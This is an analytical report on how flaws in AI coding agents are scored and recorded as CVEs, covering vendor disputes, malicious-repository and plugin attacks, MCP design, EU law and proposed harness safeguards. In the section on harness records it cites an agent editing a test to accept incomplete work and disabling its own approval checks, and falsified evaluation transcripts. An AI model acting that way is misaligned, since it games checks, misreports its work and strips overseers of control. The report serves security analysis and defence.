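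Whether a flaw in an agent is rated "network" or "local" can depend on how the agent gets the attacker's material. An agent that fetches a web page or reads an issue receives the material itself, as a browser does, so Anthropic and NVD both reasonably chose "network" for the Claude Code flaw. If a user asks an agent to download a repository and examine it, the agent requests the material, Git receives it and the harness loads it. A scorer could defend either rating in that case. Changing the Pi flaw's rating from "local" to "network" would raise its score from 4.4 to 5.4 if the developers' other ratings stayed the same.

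The rule itself is also open to a reasonable objection. FIRST gives network flaws more weight because more people can attempt the attack, but anyone with an internet connection can publish a repository, so the number of possible attackers is not much smaller than for many network flaws. FIRST can fairly reply that a victim still has to obtain the repository and open it, which CVSS counts under user interaction. Even so, few people outside the profession would guess what "local" means here.

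### Whether the attacker gained a privilege

In the advisory, which GitLab reproduces, the developers say they gave low impact ratings because the user has to act locally in an untrusted repository and the attack "does not cross a privilege boundary".

The need for user action should not count here, because the question about user interaction has already lowered the score for it. The argument about privileges is stronger, because FIRST tells scorers to count only the increase in access that an attack brings, and Pi could already do everything the user could.

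But FIRST's examples compare the attacker's access before and after the attack, not the program's. The developers themselves say the attacker needs no account on the machine and no prior privileges in Pi. After the attack, the attacker's code can read the user's files, use credentials available to Pi and reach the network. By that measure the attacker gains a lot of access, so 7.8 is a better score than 4.4.

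Pi's developers could reply with Dias's point that the user will soon run the project's code anyway, so loading the extension adds little. But if that is right, the score should be 0 instead of 4.4, because an attacker who gains nothing causes no loss, and the formula returns 0 when there is no loss. Their 4.4 falls between the 0 that follows from their security model and the 7.8 that follows from the stranger's actual access.

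Another Pi advisory shows how the boundary affects the rating. It concerns the flaw that let one user of a shared Linux machine run code as another. In the text on GitLab, the developers warn that the attacker's code could expose and change files, and cause data loss or denial of service. They recorded no loss of availability in the repository case, although the stranger's code also ran with the victim's permissions and could do much the same damage. The difference is that only the attack on the shared machine crossed a boundary between user accounts.

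The scope question in version 3.1 makes the score depend even more directly on boundaries. FIRST lists a sandbox among the mechanisms that can define a security scope, so an escape from one can count as a change of scope. If the losses are rated high and the developers' other answers stay the same, that change would raise the score from 7.8 to 8.6. Version 4.0 keeps the idea in a different form. In one of FIRST's examples, a flaw in a document reader lets an attacker damage other files on the computer. FIRST counts no harm to another system because the reader has no access controls of its own. In another example, a web application confines its users to certain folders, so a flaw that reaches files elsewhere does count as harm to another system.

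Pi without isolation resembles the document reader, and an agent that confines edits to the project resembles the web application. The theft of the same file can therefore get a higher severity score in the agent whose maker promised more protection. A buyer comparing the two scores might wrongly conclude that this agent is less secure.

### Severity is not risk

Critics of CVSS arguably expect too much from a base score. FIRST states that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. The score assumes a reasonable worst case and doesn't account for how many people use the product, how likely an attack is, or whether the user or the maker was at fault.

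The argument Pi's developers make about isolation fits better in the additional ratings that FIRST provides for local circumstances. Suppose a company runs Pi only in disposable containers that hold nothing valuable. It could start from a base score of 7.8, reduce the three losses to low, and arrive at 5.3. Another company that runs Pi beside the keys to its live systems would keep the higher score. The published base score then doesn't have to assume that everyone isolates Pi.

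In practice, many organisations use only the base score. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed CVSS users and found that 59 percent used CVSS to prioritise vulnerabilities, but only 55 percent used any of the optional ratings at work. The defence also does not resolve the Pi dispute, because FIRST's definition of severity includes what an attacker gained.

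### How consistently people score the same flaw

People who score ordinary software disagree about the same questions that divide people over Pi and Claude Code. This makes the disagreements more worrying, because the novelty of agents doesn't fully explain them.

Wunder and colleagues recruited 196 people who had used CVSS at work for six and a half years on average. Each rated four of eight known flaws under version 3.1. One flaw, in the document reader Adobe Acrobat, is much like the repository problem, because the victim has to open a malicious file that could have come from anywhere. About 60 percent called it local, which matches FIRST's published answer, and 40 percent called it a network attack. For a web flaw triggered by visiting an affected page, only 58 percent agreed with FIRST that the visit counts as user interaction. Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on the Scope metric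 for every flaw where the researchers examined it.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants returned and rated two of the flaws again. Of these participants, 68 percent gave at least one flaw a different severity level the second time. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed level, about as many upwards as downwards.

Experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. People who consulted FIRST's documents while scoring did better, but about 30 percent of participants had never read them, and a typical assessment took five minutes. Only 11 participants had taken FIRST's course on version 3.1, so the survey provides little evidence on whether formal training helps.

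These figures probably overstate everyday disagreement, since Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experienced scorers had called difficult. Earlier studies selected flaws more or less at random and still found plenty of disagreement. As Wunder and colleagues summarise them, Holm and Afridi (2015) surveyed 384 people using version 2, and 38 percent of the ratings fell in a different severity level from NVD's. Allodi and colleagues (2020) asked 73 people to rate 30 vulnerabilities under version 3.0. Computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, but scores also varied widely within those two groups.

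Specialist organisations also disagree. According to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT/CC as of 02/09/2023* (2023), NVD analysts agreed with 83.8 percent of the individual answers given by CERT/CC, a long-established vulnerability coordination centre. Each score requires eight answers, so the 44 mismatches among 272 answers average more than one per flaw.

None of these studies covered coding agents or version 4.0. That version replaced the scope metric and added a level to the user interaction metric, which may have reduced some disagreements but may equally have created new ones.

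Wunder and colleagues also included two weaknesses that cause no damage by themselves: a web server that reveals which software it runs, and a missing protection for browser cookies. Under FIRST's rules, a flaw that causes no loss scores 0, and some participants objected that neither weakness was a vulnerability. Yet more than 90 percent of the ratings for each were above 0. A severity score is therefore poor evidence that a disputed behaviour is a vulnerability, because most people who are asked to score something will give it a score above 0.

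### AIVSS and SSVC

Two other systems try to improve on CVSS. One is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common web weaknesses, began work on in 2025. Early drafts of AIVSS combined a CVSS base score with a second rating for features that make an agent riskier, such as acting without supervision, using tools and keeping a memory between tasks.

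AIVSS accounts for factors that CVSS overlooks, such as autonomy. An agent that works alone for hours can do more with a bad instruction than one that stops after each step. But Pi is equally autonomous whoever scores it, so VulDB and Pi's developers should give it about the same second rating, and the disagreement in their base scores would carry over into the result. The two Pi records and the Claude Code record discussed here have CVSS scores but no AIVSS ratings yet.

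The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University, replaces the score with a decision tree. In the version used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, analysts consider whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control. They also consider how much the affected system matters to the organisation and the public. Their answers lead to a recommended level of urgency, from tracking the flaw to acting immediately.

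CISA regularly publishes its answers to the first three SSVC questions in public CVE records and leaves the last question to each organisation. Its answers for the three agent records vary much less than the CVSS scores.

| Record | CVSS base scores | Exploitation | Can attackers automate it? | Technical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5556 (Pi, from VulDB) | 6.3 and 5.3 | Proof of concept | No | Partial |
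| CVE-2026-54325 (Pi, from its developers) | 4.4 | None | No | Partial |
| CVE-2026-54316 (Claude Code) | 6.0, 6.5 and 9.1 | None | No | Partial |

This agreement is partly due to having one scorer and fewer possible answers. Even so, a team that followed CISA's ratings would treat the two Pi records almost alike, which is sensible if they describe the same flaw. The remaining difference looks like a mistake, because the proof of concept that CISA noted in April still existed when it rated the developers' record in June.

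SSVC doesn't settle the argument about privileges either, because CISA still had to decide what the attacker gained from the Pi flaw, just as VulDB and Pi's developers did. CISA rated the impact as partial, which may be reasonable, although the stranger's code ran with all of the user's permissions.

Neither system can be used to decide where a security boundary lies, because both rate only flaws that somebody has already accepted as flaws. After Anthropic rejected GhostApproval as outside its threat model, no CVE record followed for Claude Code, so CISA had no record to add a rating to.

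## Who decides whether a flaw is recorded

A company that calls an agent's behaviour intended can decline to pay the researcher or to publish an advisory, but other organisations sometimes publish a CVE record against the company's judgement. Companies also fix flaws that never get a record. Both can happen under the rules for CNAs, the organisations that assign CVE numbers.

### What CNAs count as a vulnerability

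The CVE Program's current rules, the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. They define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. They also describe it as a set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

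The word "implicit" makes the CVE Program's definition broader than Microsoft's criteria for Windows, under which a boundary exists only if Microsoft has named it. A CNA may also consider what a product's users could reasonably expect, so a company can't rule out a record just by leaving a promise out of its documentation. However, each CNA judges what an implicit policy covers.

Behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The CVE Program gives an increase in the attacker's access as one example of an impact. Pi's developers apply a different test, based on the local user's access.

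Under another rule, CNAs should not normally count a way around an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its code contains a specific flaw. If the classifier in a feature such as Claude Code's auto mode misjudges one dangerous command, that alone probably doesn't justify a record. Mistral Vibe's record fits the rule because its harness misread a command due to an error that Mistral could correct.

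Insecure default settings are harder to classify, and the CVE Program warns CNAs to expect more disputes about them. Its guidance depends heavily on what users know. The examples in the table show how that guidance might apply to coding agents, and are not CNA decisions.

| Kind of setting | Guidance to CNAs | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A default that allows direct exploitation | Should count | Gemini CLI's old practice of trusting every folder in headless runs |
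| A default with surprising or poorly documented effects on security | Should count | Cursor running a stranger's program when a user opened a folder |
| A default that is consistently well documented and widely known | May leave out | Claude Code starting with its sandbox off |
| A well-documented change that an authorised user makes | Should normally leave out | A user turning off permission prompts |

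Cursor could argue that its case belongs in the third row, because it documents that Workspace Trust is off by default. But the rule requires a default to be widely known as well as documented, and Mindgard objected that developers expect to be able to look at files safely.

### The vendor's first say

The CNA whose agreed scope best fits the product gets the first opportunity to assign a number. This CNA is often the product's maker. If it refuses, the next step depends on whether the flaw is already public.

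If a flaw is public and the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) declines to assign it a number or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root decides the flaw is a vulnerability, it has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to direct another CNA to assign a number. If the flaw is still private and the CNA decides it isn't a vulnerability, the researcher has to use the CVE Program's dispute process, which has no such deadline.

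These rules give researchers who want a flaw recorded a reason to publish it. Publication triggers a deadline and brings in someone outside the company to judge the flaw, but it may also expose users before the company has fixed it.

A supplier's admission of a vulnerability also carries more weight than a denial. The CVE Program says CNAs should agree that a vulnerability exists when a supplier says its product has one or changes an insecure default to address one. It has no matching rule that they should accept a supplier's denial. In doubtful cases, a CNA that has made a reasonable effort should lean towards assigning a CVE number, so that people can at least identify and discuss the issue.

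Anyone can dispute a vulnerability record. The CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can then withdraw the record or keep it public with a "disputed" tag, which requires an explanation. The tag is useful in disputes about coding agents because the parties often agree on what happened and disagree only about whether it was a flaw.

Not every agent maker has its own CNA. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* quotes a speaker who named Anthropic as a potential CNA, which implies that Anthropic wasn't one yet. Under its published policy, OpenAI tells people who report flaws the reserved CVE number and lists public records on a disclosure page. If a maker has no suitable CNA, an organisation with a wider scope may decide whether to record a flaw, as VulDB did for Pi in April.

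The CVE Program does not apply new rules to old assignments. According to VulDB's *CNA Rules*, version 4.1.0 had been in force since 14 May 2025, so it governed the cases from before late August 2026.

### Guidance on AI systems

The CVE Program forbids CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) from deciding whether to assign a CVE number based solely on the type of technology, and names artificial intelligence as an example. A CNA therefore can't refuse a number just because the product contains a language model.

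The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a draft playbook from its AI working group, intended to clarify when flaws in AI products, including prompt injection, should get CVE numbers. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the same position. This doesn't settle the main dispute about coding agents, because a harness is an application and both sides already agree that it can have vulnerabilities.

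In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) sorts CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain, and adversarial attacks on AI. Many of the disputed agent flaws, such as running Git before the trust prompt, would fit the group unrelated to AI.

The CVE Program also has a pilot for AI researchers who act as CNAs. Its advice is that they should not assign a number if untrusted input could reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has little real-world relevance. This is in tension with the general advice to assign a number in doubtful cases. It makes sense for researchers whose models find thousands of flaws, but a maker could misuse it by declaring that it does not support opening strangers' repositories. That argument should usually fail the relevance test, because developers open such repositories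 every day.

### A repair without an advisory

Cursor's handling of Manifold's report in July 2026 shows that a vendor can fix a flaw without a public notice. Cursor repaired the pre-trust flaw in its command-line agent but closed the report as informative.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the flaw also let a repository's command run outside the sandbox, even if the user had explicitly turned the sandbox on. According to Manifold, which published its findings on 10 August, the repair did not fix this problem. Cursor's July changelog did not mention the new build. Manifold objected that Cursor had published advisories for the same pattern twice before, and that an advisory is how people on older versions learn they need to upgrade.

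Cursor closed the report under the rules of its bug bounty. CNAs have to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability that should get a CVE number, and Cursor's reasons are a poor basis for that decision. The attack requires a user to open the attacker's repository. Scorers can take that condition into account, but the definition of a vulnerability doesn't exclude flaws with conditions. The CVE Program also tells CNAs that they should disclose a vulnerability and give it a number if people other than the supplier need to act, and everyone running the older version of Cursor needed to upgrade.

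Once Manifold published the flaw, an outside organization could record it. A month earlier, VulnCheck had published a record of a flaw in Cursor three days after Mindgard released the details. Infosecurity Magazine gives a CVE number for the similar 2025 flaw but not for the one Manifold published.

In both disputes, whether users got a record depended less on how serious the flaw was than on whether someone outside Cursor pursued it, which is a weakness of relying on outsiders to record flaws.

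### Three records that VulnCheck withdrew

VulnCheck has also withdrawn some of its outside assignments. It published three records for Claude Code in spring 2026 and withdrew all of them within eight weeks.

The reports came from another security company, Phoenix Security. Its *Claude Code Critical vulnerability* (2026) describes how a file included by mistake in a Claude Code release on 31 March exposed the product's source code. The company began searching the code that evening and found three places where text from outside could end up in a command that Claude Code ran.

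VulnCheck published CVE-2026-35020, CVE-2026-35021 and CVE-2026-35022 on 6 April. On 13 April it tagged CVE-2026-35022 as "disputed", according to the change history in *CVE-2026-35022* (2026). All three had been rejected by 29 May. The reasons are in the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026) and *CVE-2026-35022* (2026), and in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-35021* (2026).

| Record | VulnCheck's reason for withdrawing it | Phoenix Security's case for it |
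|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35020 | The attacker must already control the user's environment settings, which is equivalent to being able to run code | An outsider can influence those settings through a project's files without running code |
| CVE-2026-35021 | Normal use of Claude Code can't trigger the flaw | A test rig that reproduced the code showed the flaw |
| CVE-2026-35022 | Claude Code's help text warns users to run it without prompts only in trusted folders | An automated build can't vet whatever a repository contains |

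Anthropic had already given two of these answers. It closed the report behind CVE-2026-35020 as informative, reasoning that anyone who controls the environment can already run code, so "no security boundary is crossed". On 3 April it closed the report behind CVE-2026-35022, which concerned helper commands that fetch login credentials. Anthropic said the helpers were meant to run commands, like a similar feature in Git. It added that people who start Claude Code from another program are "asserting control over the execution environment".

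Phoenix Security replied that Git's feature had led to at least seven CVE records since 2020. That is a fair warning that an intended feature can have vulnerabilities, but it doesn't make the feature itself a vulnerability. Git's developers responded by checking the input more strictly, and they kept the feature.

Some of VulnCheck's reasons are stronger than others. CVE-2026-35021 should never have been assigned if normal use can't reach the code. Phoenix Security tested a reconstruction of the code for that finding, which can prove that a pattern is dangerous but not that the product exposes it. The argument over CVE-2026-35020 is harder to settle. Writing a line in a project file is not the same as running code, but someone who can set anything in a user's environment can often make other programs misbehave too.

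CVE-2026-35022 is the most difficult case because it again raises the problem of consent in automated builds. VulnCheck's reason fits the rule on documented choices by an authorised user, since somebody chose to run Claude Code without prompts, but that person did not choose the settings a stranger might later add to the repository. Phoenix Security had asked for clearer documentation of the risk, among other changes, so either it overlooked the warning in the help text or Anthropic added the warning later.

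Less than a month after VulnCheck withdrew CVE-2026-35022 for Claude Code, Google published CVE-2026-12537 for Gemini CLI's automatic trust in headless runs. Claude Code behaved similarly, though its help text at least contained a warning. Google's decision makes the withdrawal look more arbitrary, and the companies' own judgements probably mattered more than the technical differences.

The withdrawn records also remain in public databases. OSV's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026), last changed on 8 July, still contains the original description and a critical score of 9.3. INCIBE shows the rejection of CVE-2026-35021 beside a score of 8.4. A security team that sorts its work by score could still spend time on either entry.

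### A shared design in MCP

In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) itself should prevent outsiders from influencing which command runs when an application starts a local MCP server. OX had found applications that allowed this.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that Anthropic declined to change the protocol's architecture and called the behaviour "expected". The commentator flyingpenguin collected similar replies from other companies in *Ox Security Report*.

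| Who answered | Position |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Starting the program is an explicit part of how local MCP servers work, and the design is "a secure default" |
| Google, for Gemini CLI | A known issue, with no CVE record and no fix |
| LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications | The application's author must check untrusted input |
| FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers | Not a vulnerability, because the specification calls for it |

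This defence is reasonable on a developer's laptop. The user chooses an MCP server because they want the program to run, and the protocol could not offer local servers without starting programs. The defence is less convincing for a public web service that accepts server definitions from visitors. The design relies on every such service to add its own checks, so "secure default" is too generous a description.

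Under CVE Program rules, if there is a secure way to use a shared design, each application that uses it insecurely must get its own record. If there is no secure way, the design must get a single record. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) that can't tell whether there is a secure way should assign separate records.

On this test, separate records were correct. OX's own list includes records for DocsGPT, Bisheng, Windsurf and other applications, and the makers of DocsGPT and Bisheng had patched their applications. If they could do that while still using MCP, then MCP can be used securely. OX's best argument is that one change by Anthropic would have protected millions of users at once, while separate repairs depend on every developer hearing about the problem. This is a good reason to improve the design even if it doesn't qualify for a record.

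Anthropic may also not have been the only party OX could ask. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*, Anthropic had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. OX first contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. But Anthropic could still have added a safer option to its reference software, which carried the design into other products.

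The headline figure of 200,000 servers is an estimate of how many might be exposed. According to flyingpenguin, OX confirmed 7,374 as vulnerable, which is still more than a handful of careless developers would account for.

### One plugin flaw in four agents

The security company AIR reported a flaw to four vendors at about the same time, which allows a more direct comparison. Plugin marketplaces can "pin" an entry to one exact version of its code, so that the author's later changes don't reach users without a review. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but didn't check that they had received it, so someone who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute different code.

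AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compares AIR's account with the vendors' public pages as of 27 September.

| Agent | Vendor's response | What the vendor told users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Nothing about the flaw in the release notes |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August | A changelog entry about verifying plugin versions |
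| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No matching changelog entry |
| Gemini CLI | Google said on 4 August that it would not fix a product it was retiring | Google had moved consumer users to another product in June |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had shipped no fix by 21 September. Nobody had assigned a CVE number by 18 September, and none of the vendors had published an advisory. Digital Matters found neither in its own search.

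None of the four companies publicly explained how it had classified the report, so their actions are the only evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI thought the behaviour worth changing. Google's reason concerned the product's future, not the merits of the report. Microsoft's position is unclear, even though the flaw directly contradicts GitHub's documentation, which says that later changes in the repository do not affect a pinned plugin.

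AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything at the time of the attack, but the victim must already have the plugin and the attacker must control its repository. Pinning is meant for cases in which a plugin's author turns hostile or loses control of an account, so it needs to work here even if, as a vendor might reply, the user chose to trust the author. Pinning also limits approval to the code that someone reviewed, which is what Immersive Labs wanted for the stranger's branch.

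The CNA rules suggest that the flaw should be recorded, probably under four CVE numbers. Products should get separate records if they don't share the vulnerable code, or if a CNA can't tell whether they do. Neither the lack of a fix nor Google's retirement of Gemini CLI prevents the flaw from being recorded. The CVE Program says CNAs should still record flaws in products that no longer receive repairs, and add a tag warning that no fix is coming, which arguably matters most to people still using a retired product.

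### The cost of each kind of mistake

A missing record does the most harm to organisations that upgrade only in response to a scanner alert or an advisory. Such an organisation could have read all nine release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 without learning that this version fixed plugin pinning.

A high internal severity rating doesn't guarantee a public notice either. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic raised its severity rating for Comment and Control to 9.4 but published no advisory. As with GhostApproval in Claude Code, anyone who relied only on CVE records would not have learned of the flaw.

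An unjustified record also causes problems. Customers ask the maker for a fix that doesn't exist, and other organisations base their own assessments on the entry. CISA assessed CVE-2026-35021 a day after publication and rated its technical impact as total, according to the April copy in the CVE Program's *Anthropic Claude Code & Agent SDK OS Command Injection* (2026). VulnCheck later decided that normal use couldn't trigger the flaw.

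Records can also discourage improvements. If CNAs treat a safer default as evidence that the old one was a vulnerability, a maker that wants to avoid a record has a reason to leave the default alone. Makers that advertise how few records they have are probably the most likely to do this.

Volunteer maintainers have less time than companies to deal with reports. AI has made this worse by finding flaws faster than people can handle them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers outside the company, who had patched 629. Outside security firms checked some of these reports first, but Anthropic sent 3,225 directly and warns that these may include false alarms. At a CVE Program (2026) forum on 30 July, participants said the growing number of reports was adding work at every stage, from checking reports to assigning CVE numbers.

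These figures show that maintainers are overloaded, but not that records for intended behaviour are the cause. Of the findings that outside firms reviewed, 94 percent were valid, so most of the burden seems to come from real flaws. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Cerkovnik, a speaker at the security conference DEF CON, who argued that organisations must accept that "not all vulnerabilities matter". This argument supports prioritising flaws once they are recorded, but gives little support to leaving them out of the catalogue.

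A mistaken record is also easier to correct than a mistaken omission. A CNA can mark a doubtful record as disputed, explain why and withdraw it, although copies may linger. When there is no record, users have nothing to dispute and may not know that anyone made a decision. This supports the CVE Program's preference for assigning numbers in doubtful cases, particularly when users can protect themselves by upgrading. The case for that preference is weaker for findings like CVE-2026-35021, where a CNA could have checked beforehand whether the product exposed the flaw.

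### The Cyber Resilience Act

European law may require the maker to report a flaw even if it has no CVE record. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers software and connected devices that companies supply on the EU market. It defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't include the maker's intentions or threat model.

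The Act's reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround being available. The manufacturer sends these reports to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. Severe incidents that affect a product's security have a similar timetable, with a final report due within a month of the fuller notification.

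The Act therefore requires far fewer reports than researchers might hope. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration doesn't qualify. Even if every vendor had accepted TrustFall, GhostApproval and AIR's plugin flaw as vulnerabilities, the researchers' tests alone would not have triggered the duty to report them.

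Calling a behaviour intended does not exempt it. Suppose criminals used a stranger's branch to start a malicious MCP server and steal a company's passwords. Anthropic could argue that the product had no flaw because the server started by design, but "susceptibility" is a broad term, and a European regulator would not have to accept Anthropic's threat model. The theft might also qualify as a severe incident, which carries a separate reporting duty.

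The label could still matter in practice. The deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, and a company that has dismissed a behaviour as harmless has less reason to look for attacks that use it.

Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to supply products with secure default settings and, once an update is available, publish information about the vulnerabilities it fixes, with a limited right to delay publication. A company that repaired a flaw as Cursor did in July would have to publish the details or defend its view that there had been no vulnerability to fix. Volunteers who share open-source software without any commercial activity do not have these duties, so the Act will not require advisories for every agent that developers use.

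## Proposals for stating and reporting boundaries

Immersive Labs got Anthropic's fullest account of Claude Code's security boundary only after reporting what it believed was a breach. In other disputes over coding agents, researchers similarly guessed what the maker had promised, investigated, and learned whether they were right when the maker closed the report. Several recent proposals would put these boundaries in writing earlier.

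### What a maker can state in advance

Microsoft's criteria for Windows show that a company can publish one list of boundaries it enforces and another of features it makes no promises about. Among agents, OpenClaw comes closest to this. A table in its documentation explains what each control does and how people commonly misread it. For example, a session key selects the conversation a message belongs to, but people mistake it for proof that the sender has permission to be there. An entry like this can save a researcher from spending weeks on a report that the developers will reject.

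A list of security boundaries would be more useful if it named the attacker that each control is supposed to stop. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* includes command approvals among the controls that create security boundaries, but later describes them as guardrails against accidental commands, not as a barrier between users who distrust each other. Perhaps the developers intend approvals to stop a manipulated model but not a hostile colleague, which would explain why they have published advisories for bypassed command rules. Readers have to infer this from the policy.

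A maker can also state what users permit when they trust a folder, as Pi's developers do in unusual detail. Trusting a project lets Pi load its settings, MCP servers, extensions, skills, system prompt files and any missing packages its settings call for. A saved decision to trust a folder also covers its subfolders, unless a closer folder has its own decision. With a similar statement from Anthropic, the maintainer in Immersive Labs' example would have known that trust extended to branches checked out later.

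Users need to know what the harness does in headless runs, when it can't prompt anyone. Pi's developers state what happens under each setting. Projects that run an agent on strangers' contributions probably need this information most, because no prompt will appear to show them if they have guessed wrong.

These statements would settle whether a maker had broken a promise. They would leave open whether it should have promised more.

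### A portable description of the harness

A published promise doesn't show which controls were on during a particular run. In October 2026, Gertler and colleagues proposed a standard record that would. It describes the harness under eight headings, including separate ones for the sandbox and the permission model, and identifies the model used with it. It covers five things:

- what the maker released
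- which parts may change afterwards, who may change them and how the harness enforces this
- the configuration at the start of a run
- every material change during the run, with the old and new values, who requested it, who authorised it and how long it lasted
- the configuration and outcome at the end

The sandbox entry has to give the sandbox's scope and exceptions and indicate whether file tools and remote services have separate limits. Readers of *HarnessSecurity-Bench* could then tell whether Claude Code's sandbox was on when its limits on file locations failed to stop the attacks.

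A record of the starting configuration could also settle arguments about defaults. *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February 2026, describes how 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. OpenClaw objects that the researchers disabled guardrails, gave the agents broad access to the command line and used no sandbox, then presented the results as typical of the default setup. But according to OpenClaw's own documentation, the sandbox is off by default and commands run on the host without approval. Part of the objection therefore fails, and a record would have shown which guardrails the researchers had disabled themselves.

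Recording changes matters because an agent can weaken its own controls gradually. In an example from Gertler and colleagues, an agent edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then turns off the approval requirement for that tool. No single change looks like a complete loss of control, but together they remove most of the supervision. When Gertler and colleagues filled in their form for Claude Code from its public documentation, they found that Claude Code did not itself produce any of the three records they want for each run, though its logs would allow the records to be partly reconstructed.

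Gertler and colleagues concede that a description "would not prevent such failures" and would only establish which controls were in force. An agent that can turn off an approval could also leave the change out of the record, so they want the log kept where the agent can't write to it and checked against independent observation of the configuration. Agents have already interfered with such evidence. Gertler and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI's evaluations in July 2026 that found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined.

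The proposal also has no mandatory field for whether the maker will repair a control that fails. Two companies could therefore publish identical records even if one treats a way around its permission prompts as a vulnerability and the other treats it as a hardening issue. The format allows extra sets of fields for particular purposes, so a security profile could add a field for this.

### Fixed checks outside the model

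In their November 2026 paper, Hegelich and colleagues address the design of the harness itself. Their principle is that "intelligence may propose actions, but it must never define its own authority". Under this approach, called mediation, the model can propose anything, and a fixed program outside the model checks each proposal before it takes effect.

Permission comes from tokens like those in Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. A token specifies which tools, folders and network addresses an agent may use, and for how long. When one agent passes work to another, it can issue a narrower token but never a wider one:

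Scope(child) ⊆ Scope(parent)

The harness also labels each session and file according to where its contents came from and whether they include secrets. After an agent reads a stranger's bug report about the calendar program, it may still edit the project and run tests in isolation, but it can no longer run arbitrary commands or use the network. The same two restrictions apply if it reads a password file, even if all of its instructions came from the user. The labels stay with the files, so one agent can't save a secret to disk for another to send out.

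This is a less drastic version of David C's recommended rule, which lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. The agent loses the most dangerous abilities but can still do a good deal of programming.

Mediation would also let makers promise something more definite. The program checks where a file path leads, not how the model or a prompt describes it, so it could detect the kind of misleading link used in GhostApproval. If it allowed an edit that its rules forbade, a researcher could reproduce the error and the maker could fix it. A classifier's misjudgement of one command is much harder to treat as a flaw, and the CVE Program's rules reflect this.

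Hegelich and colleagues tested their system on 132 prepared attack cases and 120 ordinary programming actions.

| Method | Attacks blocked | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filter for known text patterns | 58 of 132 | 0 of 120 |
| Small language model acting as judge | 132 of 132 | 118 of 120 |
| Fixed checks, before tuning | 124 of 132 | 0 of 120 |

With five more rules, the fixed checks blocked every attack, but by then the researchers knew which cases the checks had missed. Even the earlier result is weak evidence about real use, because the researchers designed both the system and the cases, and most of the cases were descriptions of actions rather than attacks on a working agent. A larger model might also have been a better judge. The principle is more persuasive than the percentages, but it doesn't remove the problem of consent, because the user can still waive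 a check.

### What OpenClaw requires from reporters

OpenClaw's developers wrote down their trust model partly because they were overwhelmed with reports and wanted something concrete to refer to when they rejected one. According to OpenClaw, GitHub showed 1,309 security advisories for the project from 10 January to 30 April 2026. The developers had published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. They had closed 95 of the 109 rated critical.

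These figures don't show that 746 reports were false, because OpenClaw judged them by its own trust model. Its examples of bad reports include "plugins execute code", which is true. The developers reject such reports because they consider the behaviour intended, and the total doesn't separate these from reports that were factually wrong.

For the fastest handling, the developers ask a reporter to provide:

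- the exact place in the current code where the flaw lies
- the version tested, and a demonstration that works on the latest one
- evidence from the published package, if the report concerns a released version
- an impact tied to one of OpenClaw's documented trust boundaries
- a statement that the attack doesn't depend on hostile operators sharing one installation
- an explanation of why none of the listed exclusions applies

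If a report omits these, they may close it as invalid or requiring no action. They also give low priority to reports without advice on how to fix the problem.

One of the three Claude Code records that VulnCheck withdrew was based on a reconstruction of the source code. The requirement for evidence from the published package might have prevented that record.

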